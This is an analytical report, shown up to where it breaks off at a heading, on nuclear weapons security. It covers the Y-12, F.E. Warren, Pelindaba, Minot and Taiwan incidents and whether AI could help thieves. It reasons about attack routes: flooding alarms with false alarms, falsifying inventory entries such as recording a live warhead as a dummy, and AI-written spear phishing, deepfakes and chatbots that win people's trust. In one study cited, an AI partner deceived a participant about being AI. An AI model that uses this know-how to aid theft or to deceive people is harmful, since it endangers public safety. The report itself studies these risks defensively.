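Y-12 relied on its guards to make up for broken equipment. If an alarm sounded where a camera was out, an officer was supposed to go and look. Federal officials told the inspector general that they could not press the contractor for repairs while guards were filling in this way, and one said the arrangement might become permanent to save money. Managers received a daily list of faulty equipment but did not assess the combined effect of the faults. The guards often learned that a device was broken only when they tried to use it. The security contractor had also cut back patrols because NNSA had told the site to plan for less money.

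Once the supervisor had taken charge, the guard force locked down the protected area, sent out response teams and armoured vehicles, and searched for other intruders. But the guards had already lost the early minutes, which count most in the standard calculation of a site's effectiveness. The intrusion does not show that anyone could have stolen uranium from Y-12, because the protesters never got inside the building and a thief would have needed time to break into it.

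### What false alarms do to guards

One senior NNSA security official thought that false alarms, and too much reliance on guards as substitutes for equipment, may have made the guard force complacent. The inspector general published no count of the alarms. Guards who heard hammering on the wall took it for maintenance work because, they said, workers often turned up in the dark without warning. NNSA questioned this account. The office that oversees shifts confirmed that people worked there early in the morning, but said that the guard contractor helped approve the work. The inspector general could not reconcile the two accounts.

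Still, the official's opinion is easy to believe, because an operator who ignores an alarm is nearly always right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a site has 100 harmless alarms a day and one real intrusion every ten years. An operator who dismissed every alarm would be wrong about once in 365,000 times. Each alarm caused by an animal or a gust of wind makes the next one a little harder to take seriously, and an operator may work a whole career without seeing a real intrusion.

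False alarms also take up guards' time. If a guard needs 15 minutes to check an alarm in person, 100 alarms a day take 25 hours, slightly more than one guard working around the clock could manage. With a working camera, an operator who needs half a minute per alarm can check all 100 in under an hour. False alarms therefore take much more time to check when cameras are broken, and Y-12 had both false alarms and broken cameras.

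An attacker could exploit this by adding to the false alarms. Suppose there are now 400 a day, the cameras are out, and the guards still have time to check only 100. If they choose at random, they will check about one in four real alarms. A sensor that picks up 90% of intruders would then lead guards to only about 22% of them.

An attacker might prefer causing extra alarms to silencing real ones. A dead sensor is plainly a fault, and the Energy Department has its sites monitor alarm lines for tampering. Extra alarms look more like the result of bad weather or ageing equipment. Staff who are tired of a troublesome sensor may make it less sensitive or stop checking it, so the attacker doesn't have to disable it. Silencing alarms is also hard. In Sandia's demonstrations, keeping real alarms off the operators' screens took much more skill than getting through a door.

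Causing false alarms is also risky for the attacker, though, because each one may bring a guard or technician to the spot. The department's sites also track how often harmless alarms occur, so a sudden rise could start an investigation. The attacker would probably have to keep causing false alarms for weeks without anyone finding the source. This is an argument about incentives, and none of the three incidents is known to have involved deliberate false alarms. At Y-12, the guards were slow to react even though the protesters had not tried this.

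Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within 24 hours of the break-in. It had fixed the camera and the broken feature by the time the inspector general's staff visited, but one newly repaired camera failed again within days. The site also added features to reduce false alarms, which is one of the jobs that developers now propose for AI. Because separate companies had been running the guards and the security equipment, NNSA put both under one contractor. The site began adding barriers around the store, and the guard contractor dropped a plan to cut 70 jobs.

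It is harder to tell whether the guards themselves improved. In a later review, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General said that an inspector had found the next day's guard test in a patrol vehicle at Y-12, and that the testers had to stop and rewrite it. The office had already reported in 2004 that two guards saw computer simulations of the scenarios in a performance test. It had also heard of improper actions in tests going back to the mid-1980s. High scores at Y-12 were therefore weak evidence that its guards would respond well.

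The equipment also remained a problem. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General (2015) traced the effort to integrate access control and physical security at Y-12 to a 2004 recommendation. *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the US government watchdog POGO, quotes the 2015 finding that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on its upgrade without meeting NNSA's requirement to integrate the two.

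### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 of the base's 150 missiles for about 45 minutes. The missiles were in silos scattered across the prairie, and the crews monitored them from underground control centres.

The cause was a badly fitted circuit card. *Missteps plague U.S. nuclear missile force* (Burns, 2013) cites the investigators' report, which found that the card was an eighth of an inch short of being fully in its slot. This jammed communications between the missiles and their five control centres. A maintenance worker had installed the card about 10 hours earlier, according to VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*, which draws on internal Air Force records and transcripts of phone calls. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was like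 50 people trying to speak at once on one walkie-talkie frequency.

Accounts differ on whether the crews also lost their intrusion alarms. The spokesman said the crews had several safety and security systems available throughout. But Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) quotes a report in The Atlantic, based on unnamed sources, that the intrusion alarms were offline, as were the alarms that show someone separating a warhead from its missile. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Missileer*, John Noonan, a former launch officer at the base, said there was "no security situational awareness" around the missiles for 45 minutes.

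The critics are probably closer to the truth about what the crews could see. Lieutenant General Frank Klotz, who headed the Air Force command in charge of the missiles, said that isolating the faulty control centre "restored" normal status monitoring, according to *Closer to the Root Cause* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. This implies that the crews had lost it. The public evidence does not rule out that some intrusion alarms reached the base by another route. VICE News reported that the Air Force could tell the missiles were still in their silos, but not whether anyone had tampered with them.

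The response was much better than at Y-12. The crews found the control centre that was causing the jam, cut it off and transferred control of all 50 missiles to another centre. *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* (Borja, 2020) explains that a single centre can take over a squadron of 50 missiles if another fails. In *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), a spokesman said the Air Force began checking the missiles' physical security as soon as it noticed the problem. Guards took several hours to survey all 50 launch sites.

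One likely reason for the difference is that losing contact was rare. Noonan had served about 300 shifts of 24 hours and had seen an individual missile drop out "maybe three or four times", or roughly once every 75 to 100 shifts, so nobody on duty could have mistaken the loss of 50 at once for a normal night. Habit may also have helped. The National Park Service notes in its history of the Minuteman missile sites that controllers frequently sent guards to make sure the silos were secure, although Air Force records show no potentially dangerous breach at any of them. Guards don't have to become careless after years of finding nothing, provided they have to go and look each time.

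The physical checks were a limited defence against theft because they took hours, while the blackout lasted 45 minutes. At many of the sites, they could only have confirmed afterwards whether a warhead was safe or missing. Stopping a thief in time would have depended on the silo's own barriers or on guards who happened to be nearby. A wide outage also spreads guards thinly, because every site is equally urgent.

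The crews at F.E. Warren also knew they had a problem, whereas operators whose screens still show that all is normal would not. The incident is therefore encouraging evidence only about visible failures.

The repairs were less impressive than the response, because the same fault had occurred twice in 1998 and the Air Force had never carried out some of the recommendations made then. One was to check that the cards were level by laying a straightedge across them after replacing any. The investigators thought this might have prevented the 2010 failure. According to Associated Press' *Air Force teams working to isolate missile glitch* (2010), the Air Force soon adopted procedures for dealing with a repeat more quickly until it had a permanent fix. Internal documents that VICE News reviewed proposed a hardware change.

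The Air Force found no sign of foul play, but President Obama ordered a review of whether hackers could attack the missiles. The review was still classified when Borja wrote. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer and a researcher at Princeton, wrote that it had found the missiles vulnerable to a disabling cyberattack. But Robert Morris, a retired colonel who helped write the review, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". Outsiders cannot check either account.

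### The raid on Pelindaba

At Pelindaba, the intruders disabled alarms themselves, so the raid resembles a blended attack more closely than the other two incidents. Shortly after midnight on 8 November 2007, four armed men got past an electrified fence and reached the emergency control centre, where they shot a member of staff. World Nuclear News' *IAEA concludes lessons of Pelindaba break-in* reports that Necsa, the state company that runs the site, said the men had disabled several layers of security and knew about the measures beforehand. A second armed group tried to break into another part of the site at about the same time.

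Disabling the alarms did not alert guards to the four men. allAfrica's *South Africa*, a 2012 call for a ministerial inquiry, reports that they moved around undetected for 45 minutes. *The assault on Pelindaba*, by the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, attributes the intruders' failure largely to chance. The supervisor due to work that night had swapped shifts with a colleague, who brought her fiancé and her dog. The dog's barking alerted the fiancé, who fought the intruders while she phoned for help, and the intruders fled. Two guards who should have been watching the cameras later lost their jobs.

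Accounts conflict on whether a patrol did better against the other group. Necsa's chief executive, Rob Adam, said within days that the second group had fled when a guard opened fire, according to AFP's *Armed gangs target SAfrican nuclear facility* (2007). Sowetan's *NO THREAT TO reactor* (2008) also describes a patrol driving the group off in an exchange of gunfire. The Center for Public Integrity, however, reports that security forces never confronted the raiders, and that the second group left soon after the first. Its account draws on people familiar with a 98-page investigation that Adam commissioned. The investigation took more than a year and may have corrected the early reports, but Necsa never published it. If the early reports are right, a patrol made up for failed alarms at Pelindaba, though only against one of the two groups.

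An IAEA team visited in January 2008 and found no evidence that sensitive nuclear areas had been under threat at any time. No published account puts the raiders at the vault that holds the uranium, which gives the finding some support. But the team also proposed improvements to training and equipment, and the agency's rules required the South African government to clear the statement. Waldo Stumpf, a former senior official in the country's nuclear programme, told the Center for Public Integrity that there was "no way" an unauthorised person could get into the vault. Roger Johnston, who had led a US team studying nuclear security, replied that anyone so sure had not thought it through. Johnston knew about the raid only from reading and conversations, but his general point that people behind several layers of protection become complacent also fits Y-12.

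The suspicion of inside help is well founded but unproven. The unpublished investigation concluded that the raiders had inside help and special training, and that they probably wanted the uranium. William Tobey, a senior NNSA official at the time, was also convinced that an insider took part, but was unsure what the raiders wanted. South African officials called the raid a routine burglary. Officials blamed China in leaked intelligence files described in Al Jazeera's *Spy Cables*. More than seven years after the raid, nobody had been charged. An insider's involvement would help explain how the raiders got past so much equipment without any known hacking, but would also make the raid weaker evidence of what a hacker could do alone.

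Some repairs took years and a good deal of pressure. South African officials pointed out that the United States had failed to keep an 82-year-old nun and two other activists out of Y-12. They agreed to further upgrades after Washington offered $8 million and threatened to withhold reactor fuel. Necsa said it had spent another $1.4 million on a new fence and a stronger emergency centre. The government refused to buy security software that Washington suggested, because it feared the Americans might have hidden a backdoor in it. The upgrades included fingerprint scanners for visitors, but a Center for Public Integrity reporter found them out of order on two visits in 2014. Each time, a guard waved the reporter through.

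## Could false inventory records hide a missing weapon?

In NTI's theft scenario, commanders at a base in Europe take weeks to discover that a weapon is gone. Inattentive guards would only partly explain such a delay, because someone should eventually count the weapons. False inventory records might explain the rest, if they made the count appear correct or led everyone to believe that no count was needed.

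### Counting weapons one by one

The armed forces track each nuclear weapon by its serial number, a method called item accounting. Bulk nuclear material, such as uranium powder, has no serial numbers, so plants have to weigh or measure it, and every measurement has some error. A plant that holds 1,000 kilograms and measures it to within 0.1% can't be sure that it hasn't lost a kilogram, and a thief who took a little at a time might never exceed the error. Even honest records can disagree. According to comments in a document from the Russian Federation Ministry of Atomic Energy about a joint accounting project with the United States, the sender and receiver of a shipment may report different weights. But measurement error can't explain why a base that should have 100 weapons finds only 99.

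The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Accountability Procedures* (2026) makes one officer at each base responsible for both the weapons and their records. When a weapon goes from storage to a missile or an aircraft, each person who takes custody must be on an authorised list and sign for it, normally after checking its serial number against the form.

Every six months, the officer and an independent colleague do a "blind" count of the weapons, writing down the serial numbers they find before comparing them with the database, so that they can't just tick off a list. If the serial numbers don't match the database, they look for an explanation in the signed transfer forms. If they find none, they repeat the whole count. If there is still a discrepancy, the base must immediately tell the Air Force office that manages its share of the stockpile, and decide whether to report a lost weapon. The Defense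 Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) reconciles each base's results with the central records.

A base may put a numbered seal on a warhead's container so that counters can check the seal instead of opening the container. This saves work and handling, but it makes the count depend on the seal and on the record of which warhead is behind it. In an emergency, the government can order a rapid count of all or part of the stockpile, which requires the base to open the containers. A base whose security systems had just failed could therefore find out fairly quickly whether a weapon was missing. The delay of several weeks that NTI describes could happen only if nobody ordered such a count or if the count went wrong.

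The six-monthly count partly depends on the records. Counters may use certified records instead of reading a serial number when reading it would mean taking a weapon system apart. The officer in charge of the account also trains the colleague who checks it. This is practical because few people know what to look for, but it gives a dishonest officer some influence over the check.

### The American and Russian databases

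DTRA runs the US stockpile database, DIAMONDS, which bases use to report changes in a weapon's status and the results of their counts. A U.S. Department of Defense privacy notice says DTRA's stockpile records include paper and electronic files, which staff can search by serial number, location or the name of a user. Paper records are a useful safeguard if they were written separately from the database, since a printout from a falsified database would repeat the false entry. According to HigherGov, a website that summarises government budgets and contracts, DTRA plans to replace servers at the end of their life and add encryption, cybersecurity and AI.

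In the early 1990s the United States worried about the security of the warheads that Russia had inherited from the Soviet Union, and began paying for better protection. An American official who worked on the programme said, in an account published by the Washington think tank the Stimson Center, that Russian storage sites were sending their inventory data to headquarters by fax. Each warhead also had a paper "passport" that travelled with it and listed every component, repair and change of custody. The Russian military estimated that a complete audit would take two to three weeks.

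In 1995 the Americans demonstrated a computerised system in Moscow, using invented data. The Russians were interested but feared that the software might contain a backdoor, or that someone might pick up signals from the computers. The software company therefore let Russian experts read its code in a secure room in California, without electronics, pen or paper. The Russian military x-rayed the hardware and supplied its own encryption, and the United States paid for shielding in the walls around the servers. The Americans could not enter the main control centre in Moscow once it was finished.

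The system eventually covered about 40 sites and cost the United States around $115 million. It records who makes each entry and when. Staff still record their work on paper at the site before entering it into the computer, which leaves a second record to compare with the computer's. Russia also tracks empty warhead containers, because someone who stole one could use it to pretend to have a warhead.

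The Russian military said the system had cut the time for a full audit to a couple of hours. That must mean an audit of records, since nobody could inspect thousands of warheads at dozens of sites in two hours. Neither country's database can detect a weapon leaving a vault unless somebody reports it, so the Stimson Center's account goes too far in concluding that both countries can show that they track all their warheads "in real time". The cooperation ended in 2013, so the account offers little evidence of how well Russia has maintained its system since.

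### What a false entry can do

False inventory records would be most useful to a thief who took a weapon quietly, probably with an insider's help, because they could delay discovery of the theft. The thief would still have to physically remove the weapon, and taking it by force would probably alert the guards, whatever the database contained.

Suppose false entries hide a theft until the next physical count. If the base counts its weapons every six months and the theft is equally likely to happen on any day, the loss will stay hidden for three months on average. More frequent checks shorten the delay, as long as the hacker can't falsify them too. The table assumes that a check always detects a missing weapon.

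| Check that reveals the loss (invented schedule) | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Physical count every six months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Monthly comparison with an independent paper record | About 15 days | About a month |
| Weekly seal check | 3.5 days | 7 days |

Checks that sometimes miss a loss can still help a lot. If a weekly seal check had only a 50% chance of revealing the loss, the average delay would be 10.5 days. The first check would come an average of 3.5 days after the loss, and the one failed check expected on average would add a week. Comparing paper records with the database is less direct, because it reveals an altered entry and somebody then has to look for the weapon.

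Even a delay of 3.5 days would give a thief plenty of time to escape. Inventory checks are therefore a poor substitute for alarms, though early discovery would help the government search for the weapon and find out who had been near it.

An auditor who compared inventory records should notice that a weapon was missing even if a thief had deleted it from the database. At a base that had held 100 weapons, the deletion would make the list match a new count of 99. But the last signed count would still show 100, with no signed transfer to explain the difference, and the national total would be one short.

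Recording a live weapon as a dummy is more dangerous. The Air Force has test and training items that look like nuclear weapons. It also tracks these by serial number, but the people who take custody of them don't need certification under the personnel reliability programme. A mislabelled weapon could therefore leave storage through ordinary procedures, carried by people who didn't know it was real. No entry would be missing from the inventory, and the thief might find the weapon much more lightly guarded.

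A false transfer record could do more harm than a deleted record, because the site that had lost the weapon would believe another site had it. A forged order could create the same confusion without any change to the database. Senders usually guard against this by treating a transfer as unfinished until the recipient confirms it separately.

Cryptography can make it harder to alter old entries without detection. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a digital version of the warhead passport for checking compliance with arms control treaties. A mathematical function turns each entry into a short code that changes if anyone alters the entry. The codes are linked in a chain, so an altered entry no longer matches the codes that follow. The design combines American and Russian functions, partly for political reasons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies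 (2023) demonstrated a similar exchange of coded passports, based partly on the earlier work with Russia.

This would be a good defence against a hacker who tried to alter a weapon's recorded history, provided that someone else held a copy of the codes. But it would not detect an entry that was false from the start. If a technician recorded a live warhead as a dummy on the first day, the chain would show only that nobody had changed the entry since.

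### Six warheads flown by mistake

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with twelve cruise missiles that were supposed to be unarmed. Six of them carried nuclear warheads, and for about 36 hours nobody noticed that the warheads were missing.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traced the mistake to a decision by Minot's staff to send a different set of six missiles from the one first scheduled. They updated the movement plan but not the documents that crews used for their daily work, so the crews collected the original set, which still had its warheads.

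Four groups should then have caught the error. The crew that opened the storage building did not check the missiles properly, and the next three groups did not follow the procedure either. Some crews at the bomber bases did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload meant looking at it. Minot kept armed and unarmed missiles in the same building, and by then marked the unarmed ones with a sheet of paper instead of placards and orange cones. The Air Force had also stopped requiring signed transfers for bomber weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the bomber's crew inspected only one of the two sets, which happened to be unarmed. The aircraft stood at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads.

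Better digital tracking could have prevented this. If the movement plan and the work documents had drawn on the same record, a change to one would have changed the other. A system that required crews to scan each missile, and blocked the release of any listed as armed, would have given them another chance to notice the error.

But armed and unarmed missiles look the same from outside, so scanning a label would show only the payload listed in the record. If that record were wrong, every scan would repeat the mistake, and crews who trusted the screen might be even less inclined to look inside. Digital tracking would probably have helped at Minot, where the error was in the work documents, but it could have made things worse if a hacker had changed the payload entry itself.

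The Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008) called the service's nuclear surety "sound, but needs strengthening", but "sound" is hard to accept after four groups in a row missed six nuclear warheads. The Defense Science Board recommended bringing back signed transfers with serial-number checks, and the Air Force now requires them for weapons that go to bombers.

Such checks take time. Air Force leaders said that loading one bomber now took three one-hour transfers, according to *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), by the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management. Crews had skipped checks before to save time. In 2007 they were hitching up the trailer during an initial inspection that should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before any other work began. A quick scan might make people less likely to skip steps, but only a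 physical check would show whether the record was right.

### Missile parts sent as batteries

In August 2006 a military depot in Utah sent Taiwan four classified assemblies that arm and fuze the warheads of Minuteman missiles. The depot's staff thought they were helicopter batteries. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Secretary Gates from the Pentagon* (2008), Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the assemblies contained no explosives or nuclear material, and that there was no evidence anyone had compromised them while they were outside U.S. custody.

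The Taiwanese military held the parts for about 17 months. The United States recovered them in March 2008, after Taiwanese officials reported the error, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DOD officials identify error in shipment to Taiwan*. After the investigation, Gates accepted the resignations of the Air Force's civilian and military heads and cited the Minot flight as part of the same decline in standards.

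Admiral Kirkland Donald's *Investigation into the Shipment of Sensitive Missile Components to Taiwan* (2008) found that the Air Force and the Defense Logistics Agency, which handles military supplies, had relied entirely on the ordinary supply system and had not followed its rules. Gates said this system was built to move large quantities of mostly cheap goods, and that mistakes were to be expected. There was no independent tracking to catch them. The investigation also found that nobody could establish a complete and valid inventory of these assemblies, and the Air Force had to reconstruct how many it had ever acquired and used. Counting the ones left on the shelf would have been little help without a reliable figure to compare the count with.

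Ordinary digital tracking would not have prevented the mistake. Shipping and receiving already exchanged information electronically, and a computer that listed a package as batteries would have sent it to whoever had ordered batteries. More automation might have made things worse by leaving fewer people to question what was in the box. Tracking by serial number would have had a better chance, because the Air Force would have known that four particular assemblies were unaccounted for.

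The Pentagon responded by managing these parts more like the weapons themselves. In a 2008 memo, it ordered the armed forces to account for every such part by serial number and to give it a machine-readable identifier. The Air Force also took over storage and shipping from the logistics agency. It wanted to know the condition and location of each part at any moment, and to keep records for the part's whole life.

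The Taiwan case is weaker evidence about complete weapons, because they had stricter rules and their own database, and because Donald did not check the warhead inventory. Nobody is known to have deliberately falsified a record in either incident, but someone who did could rely on the same habit of trusting a document or a label. The new identifiers make an item easier to track once its record is correct, but someone still has to check that the identifier is on the right part.

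## Could AI help to deceive guards and officials?

The depot staff who sent missile parts to Taiwan trusted a label, and the crews at Minot trusted their work documents. Nobody was trying to deceive them, but a thief might. Security specialists use the term "social engineering" for deceiving people into granting access, revealing information or following instructions.

AI could help deceive guards and officials in four ways. It can gather scattered facts about people and sites, write messages tailored to one reader, imitate a voice or a face, and keep up a friendship or a threat for months to gain an insider's cooperation. Researchers have tested tailored messages fairly thoroughly but have hardly tested long friendships. Most of the evidence on imitation comes from real frauds.

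### Gathering scattered facts

Guards have leaked useful information without help from AI. Between 2013 and 2021, US soldiers who guarded nuclear weapons in Europe studied for their duties with publicly visible flashcard apps, exposing sensitive security details, according to NTI's *When We Leaked Nuclear Secrets on a Free App*. Futurism, a technology news site, credits the discovery to Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists. Bellingcat confirmed some of the details by comparing the cards with other public material. All the cards disappeared after Bellingcat asked the military for comment.

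In May 2025 the Danish investigative group Danwatch and the German magazine Der Spiegel reported on a leak of more than two million documents about Russian military contracts, which revealed construction at nuclear missile bases. The journalists obtained the data even though Russia had tightened its secrecy rules for such contracts in December 2020, according to the Russian news outlet Meduza (2025). Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports in *Russian nuclear facilities discovered exposed on the Internet* that experts called the leak a "major security breach", and that the investigation did not establish how closely the builders had followed the plans.

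AI makes such leaked material much easier to use, though it did not cause either leak. Someone who spent one minute on each of two million documents would need about 33,000 hours, or more than 16 years of full-time work. A language model can screen them in a small fraction of that time and pick out the few pages a person should read.

AI can also assemble facts about individuals. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that searched the web for public information about volunteers, mostly from universities. The tool found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases and produced a wrong profile in 4%. The volunteers had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which made it easier to find the right person. Guards who follow their security training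 should be harder to research than academics, though the flashcards suggest that not all guards do.

GAO's *Information Environment* (2025) examines the same danger across the US Department of Defense. GAO investigators showed how someone could combine press releases, relatives' posts and purchased data into a profile that would help them threaten or blackmail a service member. GAO expects AI to make this profiling faster and more accurate. It cites researchers at Duke University who bought data on service members for as little as 12.5 cents per person. GAO invented its scenarios, but defence officials called them realistic and said they had already seen people target families during deployments.

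AI can't find information that nobody has recorded, which limits what a thief could learn this way. Officials who learn of a leak can also change a base's procedures, though they can't easily move its buildings. A wrong detail is a bigger problem for a thief than for a fraudster, who can try another victim.

### Tailored messages

Phishing uses deceptive messages, usually emails, to get people to open a harmful link or give away a password. Spear phishing is tailored to one person, which used to take a lot of research and writing.

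Heiding and colleagues randomly divided 101 people into four groups, emailed them, and counted how many clicked on a link. One group received an adapted spam email, and another received an email written by human experts. For the other two groups, AI wrote a separate email to each person, with human help for one group. AI did as well as the experts, with 54% of recipients clicking. But each group had only about 25 people, so the margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points either way. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while AI tailored each one. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) reported the same click rates in a journal article, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, so the later date does not mean that they tested later models.

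A much larger experiment produced less favorable results for AI. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, presented in August 2026, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested about 7,700 people at one university. The emails included 100 that people had researched and written individually. The table compares the share of recipients who clicked.

| Kind of email | 101 volunteers (2024) | About 7,700 people (2026) |
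|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | About 4% |
| Written by people for their targets | 54% (one email for the group) | 24% |
| Written by AI for each person | 54% | 10% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% | Not tested |

The click rates in the larger experiment are probably lower because everyone had received security training and knew they were taking part in a study. The volunteers in the smaller experiment had been expecting marketing emails. When people wrote to each target individually, they did more than twice as well as AI, but the 100 emails took them nearly 12 hours. AI took about 45 seconds per email, at a cost of about three cents.

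*AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, notes that they used only simple models run on their own computers. It predicts that stronger models would get more clicks, which seems likely because today's best models are far more capable than any used in either experiment.

A guard with little public information online could still be deceived by a tailored email. People with little online information clicked about 13% of the time. Those with the most were the least likely to click, apparently because the AI paraphrased long profiles loosely and lost the concrete facts that make a message convincing. Better models may handle long profiles better.

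Much of the worry about AI phishing concerns scale. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable when there are many targets. That matters to criminals who message millions of strangers. But someone planning to steal a weapon might target only a few dozen people, and a well-funded group could afford to write to each of them without AI.

Suppose a thief needs one click from anyone in an office, and each employee decides independently. With 40 employees, generic emails with a 4% click rate would have an 80% chance of getting one. AI-written emails with a 10% click rate would raise that to about 99%. With only ten employees, AI would raise the chance from 34% to 65%, but handwritten emails with a 24% click rate would raise it to 94%. AI therefore adds most when the group is small, but that is also when a thief can most easily write the emails by hand.

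Clicking a link is also only the first step in an attack. Both experiments used harmless links, and the researchers did not test how many people would have given away something valuable. An employee who clicks a harmful link on an office computer exposes that computer, but at a well-run site it cannot connect to the alarms.

### Imitating a voice or a face

Arup, a British engineering and design firm, lost $25.6 million in 2024 to fraudsters who imitated its managers. An employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes (AI-made imitations) of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He was suspicious at first but sent the money in 15 transfers, Fortune (2024) reports. According to the trade magazine Construction Management, the fraudsters had described the business as confidential, and he discovered the fraud only when he spoke to head office. Speaking to head office before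 the first transfer would have prevented the loss.

Impostors have also tried to deceive senior officials, who have staff to check their messages. In mid-June 2025 somebody opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and used AI to imitate him. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two people, according to a State Department cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio*. Fortune (2025) reported that the department warned all its embassies and consulates.

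In the same summer, hackers used a forged South Korean military identity card as bait in an email, rather than to get through a gate. The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* (2025) reports that Kimsuky, a group that researchers link to the North Korean government, sent the email to a military-related organisation. The message appeared to concern identity cards for military officials. According to Fortune (2025), a chatbot had helped to make the picture of the card, and the email led to software that could steal data.

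FBI warnings about impersonation have become broader. In May 2025 the bureau said that impostors had been using text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April to pose as senior US officials and get into people's personal accounts. Each account they entered could give them contacts to deceive next. By December 2025 the bureau had evidence of such impersonation going back to 2023, and said that the targets included officials' relatives and acquaintances, according to National Law Review's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025). In 2026 the FBI warned that criminals who pose as its own staff also use AI-generated videos. All these impostors were after money, information or access to accounts, which a victim can hand over remotely.

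### Winning over an insider

David Slater, a retired Army officer, worked as a civilian at US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces. From February to April 2022 he sent secret information about Russia's war in Ukraine to someone abroad through a dating site, according to Brading's *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*, written for the Air Force's investigators. A court sentenced him to 70 months in prison, according to Associated Press' *Retired US Army officer sentenced to nearly 6 years* (2025). None of the information he sent is known to have concerned the custody of weapons. But he sent it months before the first widely used AI chatbot appeared, so online recruitment of people with high clearances evidently works without one.

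Spies also recruit through job websites. In June 2026 the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that Chinese military intelligence had been placing thousands of adverts on these sites, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. Associated Press' *Five Eyes alliance warns that China is targeting personnel* (2026) explains that the recruiters pose as representatives of private businesses or think tanks. Recruiters have to answer every applicant, sound interested and decide who is worth more effort, and AI could do much of that work.

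Romance scams depend on the same kind of labour. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia. In a division of about 300 people that they examined closely, 87% of the staff only contacted victims and built trust. Senior staff then took over to ask for money.

The researchers then tested whether AI could build that trust. For a week, 22 participants chatted with two partners, one human and one AI, believing that both were human. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Ten participants (about 46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages. One participant asked the AI partner whether it was using AI and accepted its explanation.

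Ten and four are small numbers, and the two partners recommended different apps, which may explain part of the gap. The human partners were not professional scammers. Participants had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a guard could ignore the first message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller favour than betraying a nuclear site. But the study lasted only a week, and a recruiter could spend a year moving from small favours to larger ones.

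Intelligence specialists expect AI to change how spies are recruited, but not to take over the job. *The Digital Case Officer*, from the US policy group Special Competitive Studies Project, predicts that AI will have a large effect on recruitment within one to three years. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, agrees that AI could help intelligence officers persuade people, but thinks that meeting in person will matter more as fakes make electronic messages harder to trust.

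Mulligan also warns that AI makes it easier for a source to invent plausible information and sell it. Thieves would face the same problem, since someone who claims online to be a guard selling secrets may be a fraudster using a chatbot, or an investigator. An intelligence service can test a source over years, but a gang planning a single theft may have no safe way to check the information before acting on it.

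Coercing an employee could work faster than befriending them if AI found a debt, an affair or a child's school in their data. It is also riskier, because a frightened employee may go straight to a supervisor.

### From a deceived employee to a stolen weapon

A base does not release a nuclear weapon on the basis of a phone call alone. An impostor would also have to get past the two-person rule and the requirement for signed transfers. The staff who follow these procedures often work together, so a stranger who came to collect a weapon would stand out.

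Authentication can make imitation useless. If an order must carry a code that only the real sender could have produced, even a perfect copy of a commander's voice will not authenticate it. A call-back check, in which the recipient hangs up and calls the sender on a number already on file, gives similar protection without special equipment.

The Arup employee worked without these safeguards. He could send the money alone, and nobody had to collect it in person. A weapon thief would have to send people and a vehicle, and those people would have to convince guards face to face.

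As an invented example, suppose a caller has a 50% chance of convincing the officer in charge and a 50% chance of convincing a second person, and staff call back to check 90% of the time. If these are independent and the check always exposes the caller, the deception succeeds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5% of the time. If the second person instead always accepts the officer's judgment, and staff call back only half the time in an emergency, the chance rises to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Even then, the caller would only have convinced staff that an order was real, and the weapon would still be on the base.

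To move a weapon by deception, an impostor would have to convince everyone in the chain, whereas a phishing attack on an office of 40 needs only one careless person. AI makes it easy to produce many messages, but that is little help when everyone must be convinced.

The checks protect a weapon only if people carry them out. At Minot and Pelindaba, staff skipped checks even though nobody was deceiving them. A plausible deceptive message would probably work best on staff who already skip checks, because it would give them a reason to skip one they find tedious.

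None of the AI deceptions described here involved people who guard nuclear weapons, and none was an attempt to gain custody of anything. A government might well keep such an attempt secret, especially if it nearly succeeded.

### Where persuasion could still help

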